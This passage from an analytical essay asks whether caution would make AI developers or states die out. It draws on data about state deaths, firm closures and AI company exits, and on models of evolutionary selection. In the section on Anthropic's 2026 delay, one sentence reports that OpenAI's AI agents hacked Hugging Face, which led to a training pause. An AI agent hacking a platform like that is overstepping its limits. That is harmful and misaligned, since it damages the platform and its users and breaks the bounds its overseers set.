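But state deaths aren't independent events. In data on forcible transfers of territory between independent states from 1816 to 2025, Schultz finds that the early transfers cluster, especially around the two world wars. Germany, for example, overran much of Europe in about two years. If a large share of state deaths comes from a handful of great wars, the 80 years since 1945 are one long stretch without such a war, which is much weaker evidence than 10,000 independent trials would be. The average of 0.04 per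 cent a year describes that stretch well enough, but it is a poor guide to how many states would die in a third world war.

Other definitions give different postwar rates. Peaceful endings have removed more states since 1945 than conquest has. Adding East Germany, the two Yemens that merged in 1990, Zanzibar, which joined Tanganyika in 1964, and Czechoslovakia, which split in two at the end of 1992, brings the total to six permanent deaths and the rate to 0.06 per cent. Counting every time a foreign army replaced a government would be closer to what selection requires, and a dozen such cases would give a rate of 0.12 per cent. *Concluding Conquest*, a study of why states end military occupations, counts 42 occupations that began after the Second World War, of which 29 have ended. Treating each of the 42 as a death would raise the rate to 0.42 per cent, close to the level before 1945, but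 many of these occupations covered only part of a country.

The highest rate, 0.42 per cent, is about forty times the lowest, 0.01 per cent, and differing definitions of state death can produce that gap without any disagreement about historical facts. The lowest figure is the right one for selection by death in the strict sense, where a rival removes a state permanently. The higher figures cover events that a state often survives, sometimes with its policies intact.

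The early rates also depend on which list of states is used. *Introducing the International System(s) Dataset (ISD)* (Griffiths and Butcher 2013) uses broader criteria and lists 363 states between 1816 and 2011, a hundred of them on no earlier list. It counts 134 states in 1816, and conquest, accession and unification then reduced the number to its lowest point in 1912. About 195 states existed in 2011, so around 168 had ended by then. If all but ten of these ended before 1946, and there were never more than 134 states at a time in that period, the death rate was at least 0.9 per cent a year for deaths of all kinds. The equivalent rate on Fazal's list is about 0.7 per cent. Counting more small states therefore raises the estimated early death rate and widens the gap between it and the present rate.

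### Deaths that the standard list misses

The political scientist Douglas Lemke thinks the standard list leaves out most of the states that have died. In *How States Die* (2025), he defines a state as any populated territory controlled by state-like bodies, whether or not it is diplomatically recognised. He calls the unrecognised ones territorial contenders. Somaliland, for example, has run its own affairs since 1991, while nearly every government has treated it as part of Somalia.

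His definition changes which recent events count as state deaths. He says Somalia died in 1991, when its central government collapsed. By Fazal's definition it did not, because no other state took control of its foreign policy. In September 2023 Azerbaijan's army defeated the self-declared republic in Nagorno-Karabakh, forcing it to dissolve itself soon afterwards. The usual lists of states omit the republic, though it had a government, a territory, a population and an army.

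Lemke's chapter *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025) includes the contenders and tests whether state death became less likely after 1945. He finds a decline for territorial contenders but none for recognised states. He admits this is odd, because the conquest norm, the UN Charter's rule against taking another state's territory by force, is supposed to protect recognised states above all. He traces the lack of a decline among recognised states to his sample, which covers only the developing world. The decline found in older data also disappears when the developed countries are removed.

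One possible reason is that there was less room for a decline. Until the middle of the twentieth century, most of Africa and much of Asia belonged to empires, so there were few recognised states there to die. Many of the recognised states that did die were European, such as the German and Italian states that Prussia and Piedmont absorbed in the nineteenth century and the countries that Germany and the Soviet Union overran around 1940. If so, Lemke's result is consistent with the low death rate since 1945, and the fall to that rate happened mostly among richer countries, where most advanced AI development outside China also takes place.

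In a review of the book, Kristian Skrede Gleditsch describes the finding a little more mildly, as a norm that lowered death rates more for contenders than for sovereign states. He calls the data, which go back to 1810, a persuasive argument for studying a broader set of deaths. But Lemke counts a death when a territorial contender replaces a government, and Gleditsch asks whether other changes of regime would then have to count too. Counting every coup would make state death common, but the term would then mean little more than a change of rulers.

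### Smaller conquests

Conquest continued after 1945, though attempts to take a whole country became rare. Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, assembled new data on attempts to seize territory and found that attempts to take part of a country remained far more common than earlier researchers had thought.

The way governments take land has also changed. Before 1945, they often started a war and then occupied as much as they could. More recently, they have tended to seize a small area first and then try to avoid a war over it, which Altman calls a fait accompli. The attacker picks a place with few or no inhabitants and no garrison, such as an uninhabited island or an empty stretch of border, and gambles that the owner won't think it worth fighting for. The gamble sometimes fails, as it did when Argentina's junta landed troops in the Falkland Islands in 1982,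 expecting Britain to do little more than protest, and lost the islands ten weeks later. The Falklands did have a small garrison, which made them a riskier target than most.

Schultz's record, which runs five years past Altman's article, shows the same decline in forcible transfers after the Second World War. The decline is steeper when he adjusts for the growing number of neighbouring pairs of states that could fight over a border. Russia's seizures in Ukraine stand out in the record because they involve large areas that other states recognise as Ukrainian. Schultz also estimates that in 2025, 80 per cent of neighbouring pairs had either never had a territorial dispute or had settled their latest one at least twenty years earlier. Another 7 per cent, or 24 pairs, had an active dispute that had involved military force or threats within the previous two decades.

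The small conquests Altman documents show that states still take land from one another by force. Losing an island or a border district may frighten a government into rushing AI development, but the state survives.

### Why conquest of whole states became rare

Fazal attributes most of the decline in state death to the norm against conquest. Governments tried to write such a rule into the Covenant of the League of Nations in 1919 and the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, but Germany, Italy and Japan ignored it. After 1945 it went into the UN Charter and the founding documents of regional bodies such as the Organization of African Unity. In Fazal's account, some states obey it because they have no territorial ambitions, others because they fear punishment, and many because they think fixed borders save them from wars they would rather not fight. The best evidence for her view may be how strong states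 treat helpless ones. *Why Are Failed States' Borders Stable against External Predation?* (2013) observes that neighbours of collapsed states such as Somalia had strong reasons to encroach on their territory. Rwandan and Ugandan troops fought for years after 1998 in mineral-rich provinces of Congo, but neither government annexed any of them.

Altman doubts that the norm explains the change. A rule against taking territory forbids small seizures as much as large ones, yet he finds that only the seizures likely to start a war have declined, while those of small, empty, undefended places have not. He concludes that governments are avoiding war, and that conquest changed because war declined, rather than the reverse. This is a good argument against the simplest version of the norm, but a weaker one against a version in which other states punish large violations and let small ones pass. Other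 states sent a coalition army after Iraq annexed Kuwait, but they usually respond to the seizure of an empty reef with a diplomatic protest.

Nuclear weapons are one obvious reason to avoid war, because they make it extremely dangerous to threaten the existence of a state that has them, or of its close ally. They explain the survival of the great powers better than that of other states, since most states have no nuclear weapons and many have no nuclear-armed ally. Kuwait, for example, had neither when Iraq invaded it.

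The United States then sent an army to restore Kuwait, and some scholars think the ban on annexation depends on this willingness to defend other countries' borders. Vanderbilt Law School's *The Prohibition of Annexations is Foundational to the World Order* says that American security commitments have historically upheld the ban, but that these commitments are now at great risk, partly because of President Trump's threats towards Canada and Denmark. American support was never consistent. Schultz points out that the United States tolerated seizures of territory by its partners Israel in 1967 and Turkey in 1974. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) finds that the wider ban on force has been similarly uneven. It credits the legal order with remarkable success in preventing war between great powers and discrediting conquest, but adds that powerful states have broken the rules often enough to erode faith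 in them.

One economic explanation, which doesn't depend on law or American soldiers, is that conquest has become less profitable. When land was the main source of wealth, a conqueror who took a province gained its harvests and taxpayers. A modern economy depends more on skills, machines and trade, and a government can buy another country's oil or copper for much less than a war would cost. Schultz cites research by Markowitz and colleagues which found that richer states, and states less dependent on natural resources, make fewer territorial claims. Kuwait fits this explanation rather well, since much of its wealth came from oil.

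It is hard to choose between these explanations because the atomic bomb, the UN Charter and American dominance all arrived in 1945, and trade grew quickly in the following decades. Latin America offers a partial test because its governments had settled most of their border disputes by the 1930s, before any of these changes. Schultz notes that none of the region's settled borders came back into dispute during the Second World War. Africa's new governments agreed in the 1960s to keep the colonial borders, mainly because they feared what would follow if anyone began to redraw them. Kenya's ambassador, Martin Kimani, reminded the Security Council of this bargain in February 2022: "We agreed that we would settle for the borders that we inherited." Neighbours can apparently keep such a bargain for decades without an outside power to enforce it.

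The causes probably reinforce one another, but if American backing matters most, the death rate could rise within a few years of its withdrawal. If the falling value of land matters most, the rate should stay low until territory becomes valuable again or conquest becomes easy.

Safe borders have also changed how governments behave at home. Fazal cites the political scientist Boaz Atzili, who found that fixed borders freed the leaders of weak states from the need to guard against their neighbours. Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled Zaire from 1965, didn't need a strong army to defend its borders and could concentrate on enriching himself. Among the firms Alchian describes, losses would soon have closed one run like that. Zaire lasted for decades. When rebels with Rwandan support overthrew Mobutu in 1997, the country got a new government and a new name but kept its borders.

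## How fast selection by death works among firms and among states

In 2015 J. C. Sharman reported that more than one in ten American firms disappear each year, compared with fewer than one in a thousand states. Firms therefore die at least a hundred times as often as states, and the ratio is larger still if we count only violent state deaths, which have occurred at a rate of about 0.04 per cent a year in the postwar period. But even a death rate of one in ten changes a population's behaviour quite slowly, so the evolutionary argument is weak for firms too.

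### Which firms close

The best record of firm exit is a yearly count of American businesses that runs from 1978 to 2023 (U.S. Census Bureau, *2023 Business Dynamics Statistics Data Available*, 2025). Economists at the Federal Reserve, Crane, Decker and colleagues, used an earlier edition to calculate the normal closure rate before the pandemic in *Business Exit During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2022). They found that about 7.5 per cent of firms, or roughly 400,000, closed each year between 2015 and 2018.

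This is somewhat below Sharman's figure, and the rate depends on what one counts. Establishments, which are single places of business such as one shop in a chain, close more often than firms. Crane and colleagues put the rate for establishments at 8.5 per cent a year. A newer source, the US Small Business Administration Office of Advocacy's *Frequently Asked Questions About Small Business* (2026), gives 1.2 million permanent closures of establishments in 2023, which works out at about 13 per cent of the total. Even in the Great Recession, the exit rate for firms rose by only about 1.5 percentage points.

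Closure rates differ greatly with an establishment's age. The SBA Office of Advocacy gives average survival rates for new establishments with employees from 1994 to 2022, which can be converted into yearly closure rates.

| Age of establishment | Share that survives the period | Closures per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 years | 67.7% | 18% |
| 2 to 5 years | 72.7% | 10% |
| 5 to 10 years | 69.5% | 7% |
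| 10 to 15 years | 76.1% | 5% |

Recent cohorts have done slightly better than these averages. Of the businesses that opened in the year to March 2019, 51.6 per cent were still operating five years later (Axios, 2025), compared with a long-run average of 49.2 per cent. Of the establishments born in 2013, 34.7 per cent were still operating after ten years (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2024), compared with an average of 33.9 per cent.

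Most of the firms that close are also tiny. Crane and colleagues find that firms with fewer than five employees drive the overall closure rate. More than 20 per cent of the newest of these firms close in a year, compared with well under 10 per cent of those that have lasted ten years. The 7.5 per cent of firms that close each year employ only about 2 per cent of workers, so the average closing firm has roughly a quarter as many employees as the average firm. In *Factory Closures Are Concentrated Among Small and Young Establishments*, Poleg finds the same pattern in 2025 manufacturing data. Young establishments closed at nearly four times the rate of those at least ten years old, and the smallest establishments accounted for 77.1 per cent of closures.

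OpenAI and Google are among the 21,041 American businesses with 500 or more employees, out of about 6.4 million that employ anyone. Ordinary closure rates mostly reflect small businesses, so they greatly exaggerate the risk that companies this large will shut down. But closure statistics also miss acquisitions, which are how large companies usually disappear. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Research Data on Business Employment Dynamics by Age and Size* follows a business through changes of ownership, so a takeover may not count as a closure. *The Mortality of Companies* (2015), by Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, does count takeovers. It found that about half of more than 25,000 listed North American companies disappeared within ten or eleven years, whatever their age, or between 6 and 7 per cent a year. An annual exit rate of 7 to 10 per cent is therefore reasonable even for big companies,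 as long as exit includes takeovers.

### How much of productivity growth comes from exit

Closures could still change an industry quickly if the firms that close were much worse than the rest. Economists have studied this for productivity, the output a business gets from its workers and other inputs. An industry's average productivity rises when existing businesses improve, when customers move to more productive businesses, when less productive businesses close, and when more productive ones open. With records for every plant, economists can calculate how much each of these contributed.

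Crane and colleagues cite two well-known studies of this kind, both by Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan. The first, published in 2001, covers American manufacturing between 1977 and 1987. Improvement inside surviving plants accounted for about 48 per cent of productivity growth. Shifts in output among surviving plants accounted for about 26 per cent, and the closing and opening of plants for the other 26 per cent.

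So exit and entry together accounted for about a quarter of the growth. Exit alone accounted for less, because a new plant with modern machines raises the average even if no old plant closes. A method that Marc Melitz and Sašo Polanec published in 2015 isolates the effect of exit by multiplying the closing firms' share of the industry by how far their productivity lags behind the survivors'. In the American data, closing firms have 2 per cent of the workers. If they were 20 per cent less productive than the survivors, an illustrative figure, their exit would raise average productivity by 0.4 per cent a year.

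In their second study, from 2006, Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan found that nearly all the growth in output per worker in American retail during the 1990s came from new shops that displaced less productive ones. This looks like a strong counterexample, but much of the change happened inside companies, as chains shut weak shops and opened better ones elsewhere. In 2003, Richard Disney, Jonathan Haskel and Ylva Heden found that British manufacturers with several plants also closed the poor performers. In these cases managers used the figures to decide what to close, whereas Alchian's travellers never work out which road has the petrol.

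Competition also eliminates unproductive firms more easily than cautious ones, because low productivity raises a firm's costs immediately. A firm that skips tests saves money this year but may lose more later in lawsuits or cancelled contracts. The gap in death rates between cautious and reckless firms, which nobody appears to have measured, might therefore be small, or reckless firms might even die more often.

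### Exits among AI developers

Few leading AI developers have disappeared since 2023. A fair count needs a list from the start of the period, because one drawn up today would omit companies that people have forgotten. In July 2023 seven companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. By December 2026 six of them were still developing advanced AI as separate companies. One exit in about 21 company-years is a rate of about 5 per cent a year, close to the normal rate for firms. But with only one exit, the true rate could be between about 0.1 and 27 per cent.

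The missing company is Inflection, maker of the chatbot Pi. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of its three founders and most of its staff, and paid to license its technology. The rest of Inflection turned to selling software to businesses. Inflection is the best candidate for a company that died because it was cautious, since its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, had recently published a book about containing AI. But the usual explanation for its failure is financial. Pi was free and had to compete with ChatGPT, and better models would have needed far more computing power.

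Amazon made a similar deal with Adept in June 2024, and Google with Character.AI that August. Adept said it would otherwise have had to focus heavily on raising money to train models. Character.AI fits the evolutionary argument particularly badly. Its founders had left Google in 2021, after Google declined to release a chatbot they had built there. They started Character.AI to move faster than Google would allow, and returned to work for Google three years later.

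Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX took over his AI company, xAI, in February 2026. Researchers at rival companies had criticised xAI in 2025 for releasing Grok 4 without a safety report, so caution is unlikely to have caused the takeover. The takeover counts as a firm exit, but Musk controlled both companies, and xAI's practices could easily have survived it.

Other developers fell behind without closing. The Chinese company 01.AI stopped training the largest models around the start of 2025. Stability AI, a British company that had let anyone download its image generator, nearly ran out of money in 2024 before new investors rescued it. Extra testing can make a company run out of money by delaying its products, but careless companies ran short too, and the price of computing power adequately explains most of these cases.

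### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had postponed pretraining its next Claude model by at least six weeks, from November to January. (Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, when a model learns from a huge body of text and other data.) He wanted the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. He said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if necessary (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment (Rojas 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

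Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", though he has an obvious interest in making the sacrifice sound large. He wrote that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). If Anthropic led an American rival by three months, the delay would use up about half of that lead, compared with an eighth to a quarter of a 6 to 12 month lead over China. The delay therefore matters much more in competition between American companies than between the two countries.

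The delay tests whether a leading developer loses its position by being cautious, and in early December 2026 nobody yet knows the result. Anthropic might lose customers or researchers to OpenAI and Google. It might also lose nothing, because its existing models remain on sale and some customers may prefer a company that takes its time. Lotz notes that Anthropic went public less than two weeks before the announcement, so shareholders can now react too.

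Even a bad result would be weak evidence about selection by death. In August, Kahn (2026) reported that Anthropic was on course for annual revenue of $65 billion, and a company of that size can fall from first place to fourth without closing. Rivals are also an imperfect comparison, because OpenAI had stopped training for two weeks earlier in the year after its AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. If several companies slow down at different times, it will be hard to isolate the effect of any one delay. In September, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, raised a related objection when he commented on earlier slowdowns to Fortune (2026). He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of companies deciding case by case.

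### The speed of selection by death

To estimate how quickly selection by death could work, suppose that caution shortens a player's life. Let x be the share of reckless players in a large population. Cautious players die at a yearly rate d_c and reckless ones at a yearly rate d_r. New players replace the dead, with the same mix of cautious and reckless as the survivors.

In each year the population loses x·d_r reckless players and (1 − x)·d_c cautious ones. A share x of all the newcomers is reckless. The share of reckless players therefore changes at the rate

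x × [x·d_r + (1 − x)·d_c] − x·d_r = x(1 − x)(d_c − d_r)

The last bracket is the death-rate gap. The factor x(1 − x) makes change slow at the beginning, when few reckless players can produce successors, and at the end, when few cautious players remain.

It is easier to follow the odds, x/(1 − x), because they grow at a constant rate equal to the gap. As x goes from 10 to 90 per cent, the odds go from 1/9 to 9, which is an increase of 81 times. The natural logarithm of 81 is 4.39, so

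years from 10% to 90% = 4.39 / death-rate gap

One can check the figure of 81 with a hundred players, ninety cautious and ten reckless. Even if only cautious players die and nobody replaces them, about 89 of the ninety must die before the reckless make up 90 per cent of those left.

Now suppose cautious players die twice as often as reckless ones. If the average death rate is 10 per cent a year when the two kinds are equally common, cautious players die at 13.3 per cent a year and reckless ones at 6.7 per cent. With that gap of 6.7 percentage points, the change takes 66 years. With an average death rate of 0.1 per cent, Sharman's upper limit for states, the same change takes 6,600 years.

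| Average death rate | Years if cautious players die twice as often | Years if only cautious players die |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (Sharman's lower limit for firms) | 66 | 22 |
| 7.5% (US firms, 2015–2018) | 88 | 29 |
| 0.6% (violent state deaths, 1816–1945) | 1,100 | 370 |
| 0.1% (Sharman's upper limit for states) | 6,600 | 2,200 |
| 0.04% (violent state deaths since 1945) | 16,500 | 5,500 |

The right-hand column assumes that every death is on the cautious side, so it shows the fastest that selection by death can work at a given average death rate. For states since 1945, that is 5,500 years, which is longer than any state has existed. Errors in counting state deaths hardly matter at this scale, since the figure would still be 550 years if the true postwar rate were ten times higher.

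If half of the world's 200 states were reckless and cautious states died twice as often as reckless ones, a decade at the postwar death rate would raise the reckless share from 50 per cent to about 50.07 per cent, or by an eighth of one state. Under the same assumptions, a decade among firms with an average annual death rate of 10 per cent would raise the reckless share from 50 to 66 per cent, still leaving a third of firms cautious.

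Selection by death is therefore too slow to decide an AI race, even among firms. If six weeks is a substantial delay, a process that takes 66 years will have little effect on the outcome. To finish in ten years, it would need a gap of 44 percentage points, or about 36 per cent of cautious firms closing every year while no reckless firm closed. Even the newest and smallest American businesses don't close at close to that rate for ten years in a row.

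The figure of 66 years is also based on counting a corner shop and a software giant equally. Weighted by employment, the firm exit rate is 2 per cent a year instead of 7.5, and the time rises to about 330 years. Copying can be much quicker than death. In the race model with strong selection, recklessness spread by copying from 1 to 99 per cent of players in about 14 yearly reviews. The same change would take almost 140 years through death at an average rate of 10 per cent.

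### When only a few players compete

The formula describes x as moving smoothly, which is reasonable for thousands of firms but misleading for three great powers. Han points out that the equations evolutionary theorists use for smooth change assume very large populations, and that smaller populations need methods that include chance.

The standard tool for the effect of chance is the Moran process, which the Australian statistician Patrick Moran published in 1958. The population stays at N players. At each step one player dies, and a newcomer of the same kind as one of the survivors, picked at random, takes its place. Let r be the cautious death rate divided by the reckless one, so that r = 1.1 means cautious players die 10 per cent more often. A step that adds a reckless player is then r times as likely as a step that removes one, whatever the current mix. (In the textbook version, successful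 players reproduce more often instead of dying less often, but the chance of taking over is the same.)

Sooner or later one kind replaces the other completely. If a single reckless player starts among N − 1 cautious ones, the probability that recklessness takes over is

(1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/r^N)

When r is 1, the formula no longer applies. Every player then has an equal chance of being the one whose successors fill the population, so the probability is 1/N.

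| Chance that one reckless newcomer takes over | 100 players | 3 players |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds die equally often | 1% | 33.3% |
| Cautious players die 10% more often | 9.1% | 36.6% |
| Cautious players die twice as often | 50% | 57.1% |

A 10 per cent advantage makes a newcomer among a hundred players nine times as likely to take over as it would be with no advantage. Among three players, the same advantage raises the newcomer's chance by only 3.3 percentage points, and the outcome depends almost entirely on drift, the part of the change that comes from chance.

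Caution can also come back by luck in a small group. If cautious players still die 10 per cent more often, a single cautious newcomer takes over a group of a hundred where everyone else is reckless about once in 138,000 attempts. In a group of three, it takes over more than 30 per cent of the time, not much less than the 36.6 per cent for a reckless newcomer among cautious players. Even if cautious players died twice as often, the cautious newcomer would take over a group of three about one time in seven.

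If cautious states died until all three leading powers were reckless, an observer would learn very little about whether recklessness helps a state survive, because the same outcome would occur almost as often if recklessness didn't help at all.

A small group becomes uniform after fewer deaths. With three players, one kind takes over after about three deaths on average. Three firms with a death rate of 7.5 per cent a year would have three deaths in about 13 years, so they could become uniform within a generation, mostly by accident. Three states with a death rate of 0.04 per cent a year would need about 2,500 years. This estimate also assumes that a new great power appears whenever one dies, which nothing in history guarantees.

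### Assumptions that change the answer

The results depend a good deal on the assumption about newcomers. If nobody replaces the dead, the odds of a player being reckless still grow at a rate equal to the gap in death rates, and the times stay the same. But new firms don't have to resemble the survivors. Founders bring ideas from universities or previous employers, and some start a company because they dislike how the existing ones behave. Suppose half of all newcomers are reckless regardless of who has survived, and cautious players die twice as often as reckless ones. The reckless share then moves towards two thirds and stays there, so selection by death never eliminates caution.

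Conquest could instead speed up selection. If a reckless state replaces every state that dies, whether by conquering it or by founding a new government, the reckless share grows from 10 to 90 per cent in a time of only 2.2 divided by the cautious death rate. When cautious states die twice as often as reckless ones, this is four times as fast as the main formula gives, which cuts 6,600 years to about 1,650 and 66 years to between 16 and 17.

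State deaths also come in clusters, so a yearly average can hide a sudden change. The formula depends on the gap in death rates added up over time, and one great war can add centuries' worth to that total. But even a war that destroyed a quarter of all cautious states and an eighth of all reckless ones, an enormous loss by historical standards, would raise the reckless share only from 10 to 11.5 per cent. Reaching 90 per cent would take 28 or 29 such wars. A single war could do it only if it destroyed nearly every cautious state and spared the reckless ones.

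Among firms, the most important assumption is that every player counts equally. If x is instead the reckless firms' share of the market, the gap can be a difference in growth rates, and reckless firms can gain share even if every firm survives. If their sales grow 50 percentage points a year faster than those of cautious firms, their share would rise from 10 to 90 per cent in about nine years. Young AI companies have grown fast enough to make such gaps possible, so selection through growth is much more plausible than selection through closure. Cautious firms would be smaller and have less influence over how the technology develops, but they would still be free to test their own products.

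All of these times assume that cautious players die more often than reckless ones, and no evidence supports the factor of two. If reckless players die more often, the gap is negative and the same formula gives the time caution takes to spread. History offers some evidence on whether cautious or reckless states are more likely to die.

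## Whether the states that die are the cautious ones

Nobody appears to have directly compared the death rates of cautious and reckless states. This would be hard to do because governments rarely publish how thoroughly they test their weapons. But political scientists have studied which states die, and their findings give little support to the idea that caution makes a state more likely to die.

### States between rivals

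Fazal studied state deaths with event-history analysis, a method medical researchers use to study how long patients live. It estimates how much a trait raises or lowers a state's chance of dying in a given year. She accounted for each state's power and alliances and for the change after 1945. Buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were significantly more likely to die than others, while the relationship between power and survival was "tenuous".

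Fazal argues that buffer states are in danger because neither rival can credibly promise to leave them alone. Each fears that the other will take the country between them and grow stronger, so each has a reason to take it first. Belgium, between France and Germany, is an example. The great powers, including Prussia, guaranteed its neutrality by treaty in 1839, but Germany overran it in 1914 and again in 1940. In her later book, she allows for rare exceptions, where something limits the neighbours' resources or their incentive to attack.

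Valeriano and Van Benthuysen (2012), in *When States Die*, found that involvement in a territorial dispute reliably predicts state death. If buffer states have more of these disputes, their location might matter only indirectly. In the chapter *Political Geography and the Survival of States* (2025), Lemke tested both explanations on his larger set of states, which includes unrecognised ones. He found strong evidence that being a buffer is dangerous and none that territorial disputes are the underlying cause. Buffer states also lose more wars, which partly explains why more of them die.

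It makes little difference to the evolutionary argument who is right, because neither a country's location nor a border dispute has any obvious connection with how long it spends testing software. Suppose 40 of 200 states are buffers, and half the states in each group are cautious. If only ten states die, all of them buffers, about five will be cautious and five reckless. About half of the remaining 190 states will still be cautious.

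The weak link between power and survival is a bigger problem, because the argument depends on it. Caution is supposed to slow a state's weapons development, which reduces its power and so makes it more likely to die. Suppose caution reduces a state's power by a tenth, and this loss raises its risk of death by a twentieth. At the postwar rate of 0.04 per cent a year, the death rates of cautious and reckless states would then differ by 0.002 percentage points, and the reckless states' share would take about 220,000 years to grow from 10 to 90 per cent. These figures are invented, so they can't give the true time, but they show how quickly a selection effect shrinks when it depends on two weak links.

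Lemke goes further than Fazal and finds that state strength is unrelated to state death. He also finds that winning conflicts is not associated with longer survival, contrary to what most scholars assumed. Gleditsch, however, reads the same book as evidence that losing a war raises the risk of death. The two findings are compatible, since a country that avoids wars may last as long as one that wins them.

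Power may still help a country under attack. A simple comparison of strong and weak states can understate the protection it gives, because strong states get into more wars and weak states look for protectors. The averages also come mostly from ordinary countries, while the race for advanced AI involves two very unusual ones. Still, anyone who thinks that falling behind is fatal has to explain why two centuries of data show so little sign of it.

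### Unrecognised polities and states without armies

The best historical evidence for the evolutionary argument comes from colonialism. European armies with better weapons and more money conquered many societies that had fallen behind them technologically, most of which never appear on the standard lists of states. But technology alone didn't decide which societies were conquered. David Strang (1991), in *Anomaly and Commonplace in European Political Expansion*, found that polities which Western governments recognised as sovereign were much less likely to become colonies than unrecognised ones. In Sharman's account of this research, Europeans colonised 263 unrecognised polities, while recognised states almost never lost their sovereignty.

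Strang thinks the balance of power explains this difference poorly. He puts more weight on membership in a community of governments that recognised one another and treated outsiders differently. A sceptic could answer that Europeans recognised the polities they couldn't easily conquer, so recognition was partly a sign of strength. Ethiopia fits that reading, since it defeated an Italian army in 1896 and kept its independence for another forty years. Thailand fits it less well. Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions*, which introduces research on the non-European polities that escaped conquest, describes how Thai leaders stayed neutral between Britain and France and cultivated Russia to restrain the French. According to that research, survivors modernised selectively and made some military innovations, but they also made well-timed concessions and practised far-sighted diplomacy.

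So laggards did die in large numbers when they were not recognised as states. Every country with a serious AI programme is now recognised or, like Taiwan, has powerful supporters among the recognised states. The colonised peoples had also fallen behind for reasons that had nothing to do with caution about new weapons.

Sharman uses micro-states, countries with tiny populations, to show that the smallest states don't disappear first, which they should if weakness itself were fatal. Liechtenstein, which has about 40,000 people, disbanded its army in 1868 and survived both world wars, whereas Germany annexed neighbouring Austria, which had an army, in 1938. Nauru and Tuvalu have no armies and little more than 10,000 people each. Decolonisation increased the number of such countries at a time when, according to the selection argument, competition should have been eliminating them.

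Micro-states survive partly because they have protectors and partly because hardly anyone wants to conquer them. A great power can't count on being overlooked. The survival of micro-states is therefore weak evidence of how the United States or China would fare after falling behind, but it counts against the general rule that states must keep up or die.

### Whether aggression pays

Starting rash wars is different from cutting safety, but there is much more evidence on rash wars, so it is tempting to apply that evidence to safety.

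The defeats of Germany and Japan suggest that selection works against rashness. In 1941 Germany invaded the Soviet Union while still at war with Britain. That December Japan attacked the United States, whose economy was several times the size of its own, and Germany declared war on the United States days later. The occupations ended the policies of conquest and removed the people who made them, and Japan's 1947 constitution renounces war.

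The same war also provides examples on the other side. Most of the states that Germany overran had attacked nobody. The Soviet Union, which invaded Poland and Finland in 1939 and annexed the Baltic states in 1940, finished the war larger than it began. *Fortune Favours the Bold* (Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman, 2011) cites research covering a longer period, which found that countries lost between a quarter and a half of the wars they started after 1500, and most of those they started after 1945.

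Governments remain surprisingly optimistic about war, given this record. Johnson and colleagues built a computer model to test whether overconfidence could have spread because it gave states an advantage. The model has 50 states on a grid of 900 provinces. In each step, a state collects one unit of resources from every province it owns. It then estimates its chance of beating each neighbour and attacks the one it thinks it is most likely to beat, if it puts that chance above one half. The winner takes a province from the loser. When a state loses its capital, its other provinces become independent and keep the old state's level of confidence.

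An overconfident state multiplies its own strength by a number greater than one when it decides whether to fight. It judges its neighbours' strength correctly, and real strength determines who wins. A state with 60 units of resources and a multiplier of two will think it has 120 and attack a neighbour with 100, which an unbiased state with 60 units would leave alone.

Overconfident states came to dominate, even though their extra wars were all against stronger opponents. Johnson and colleagues tried 162 combinations of settings without war costs, and the median state at the end was overconfident in every one. It overestimated its strength by a factor of 1.6 on average, and by about four in one example run, but extremely overconfident states did badly.

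The paper gives several reasons why overconfident states can do well. They fight more often, so although many destroy themselves, a few win several wars in a row and become large enough to keep winning. They also tend to attack the same weak neighbour at the same time, which forces it to divide its defences. And if states normally wait for a big advantage before attacking, overconfidence offsets that hesitation. For example, a state that attacks only when it thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning would normally pass up a war with a 60 per cent chance, but overconfidence can lead it to fight.

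Johnson and Fowler (2011) reached a similar result in *The Evolution of Overconfidence* with a simpler model in which two individuals can each claim a resource. An individual who claims it alone gets it without a fight. If both claim it, they fight, both are harmed, and the stronger one gets it. Overconfidence spreads when the resource is valuable enough compared with the harm from fighting.

Suppose, for example, that the resource is worth 10, a fight does 2 worth of damage to each side, and the rival backs down half the time. A player with a 40 per cent chance of winning a fight gains 6 on average by making a claim, because half the time it gets 10 without a fight and otherwise it averages 4 − 2 = 2. If a fight does 20 worth of damage, the same claim loses 3 on average. A player who underrates the danger does well in the first case and badly in the second.

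The world since 1945 looks more like the second. Johnson and colleagues found that the advantage of overconfidence shrank as they raised the cost of war, and reversed if states were willing to attack at poor odds. They also left out defensive alliances, which defeated Germany. They don't claim that overconfidence is still an advantage, and they give reasons why it probably isn't, including the norm against conquest and the resistance that occupiers now face. Most of their simulations ended with a single state controlling the whole map. Selection of that kind requires many conquests, and there have been very few in the past eighty years.

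These results can't be applied directly to safety-cutting, whichever way they point. Johnson and colleagues distinguish three kinds of bad judgement: an aggressive state attacks whether or not it expects to win, a risk-taker attacks knowing that the odds are poor, and an overconfident state attacks because it has misjudged them. None of these is the same as fielding a weapon that fails because nobody tested it. One plausible connection is that an army that skips its trials may not know how unreliable its equipment is, and so may overrate its strength. But evidence on safety-cutting itself has to come from elsewhere, such as the nuclear submarine fleets of the Cold War.

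### Two nuclear submarine fleets

The United States and the Soviet Union raced to build nuclear submarines from the 1950s until the end of the Cold War. They never fought each other at sea, and they had very different safety records.

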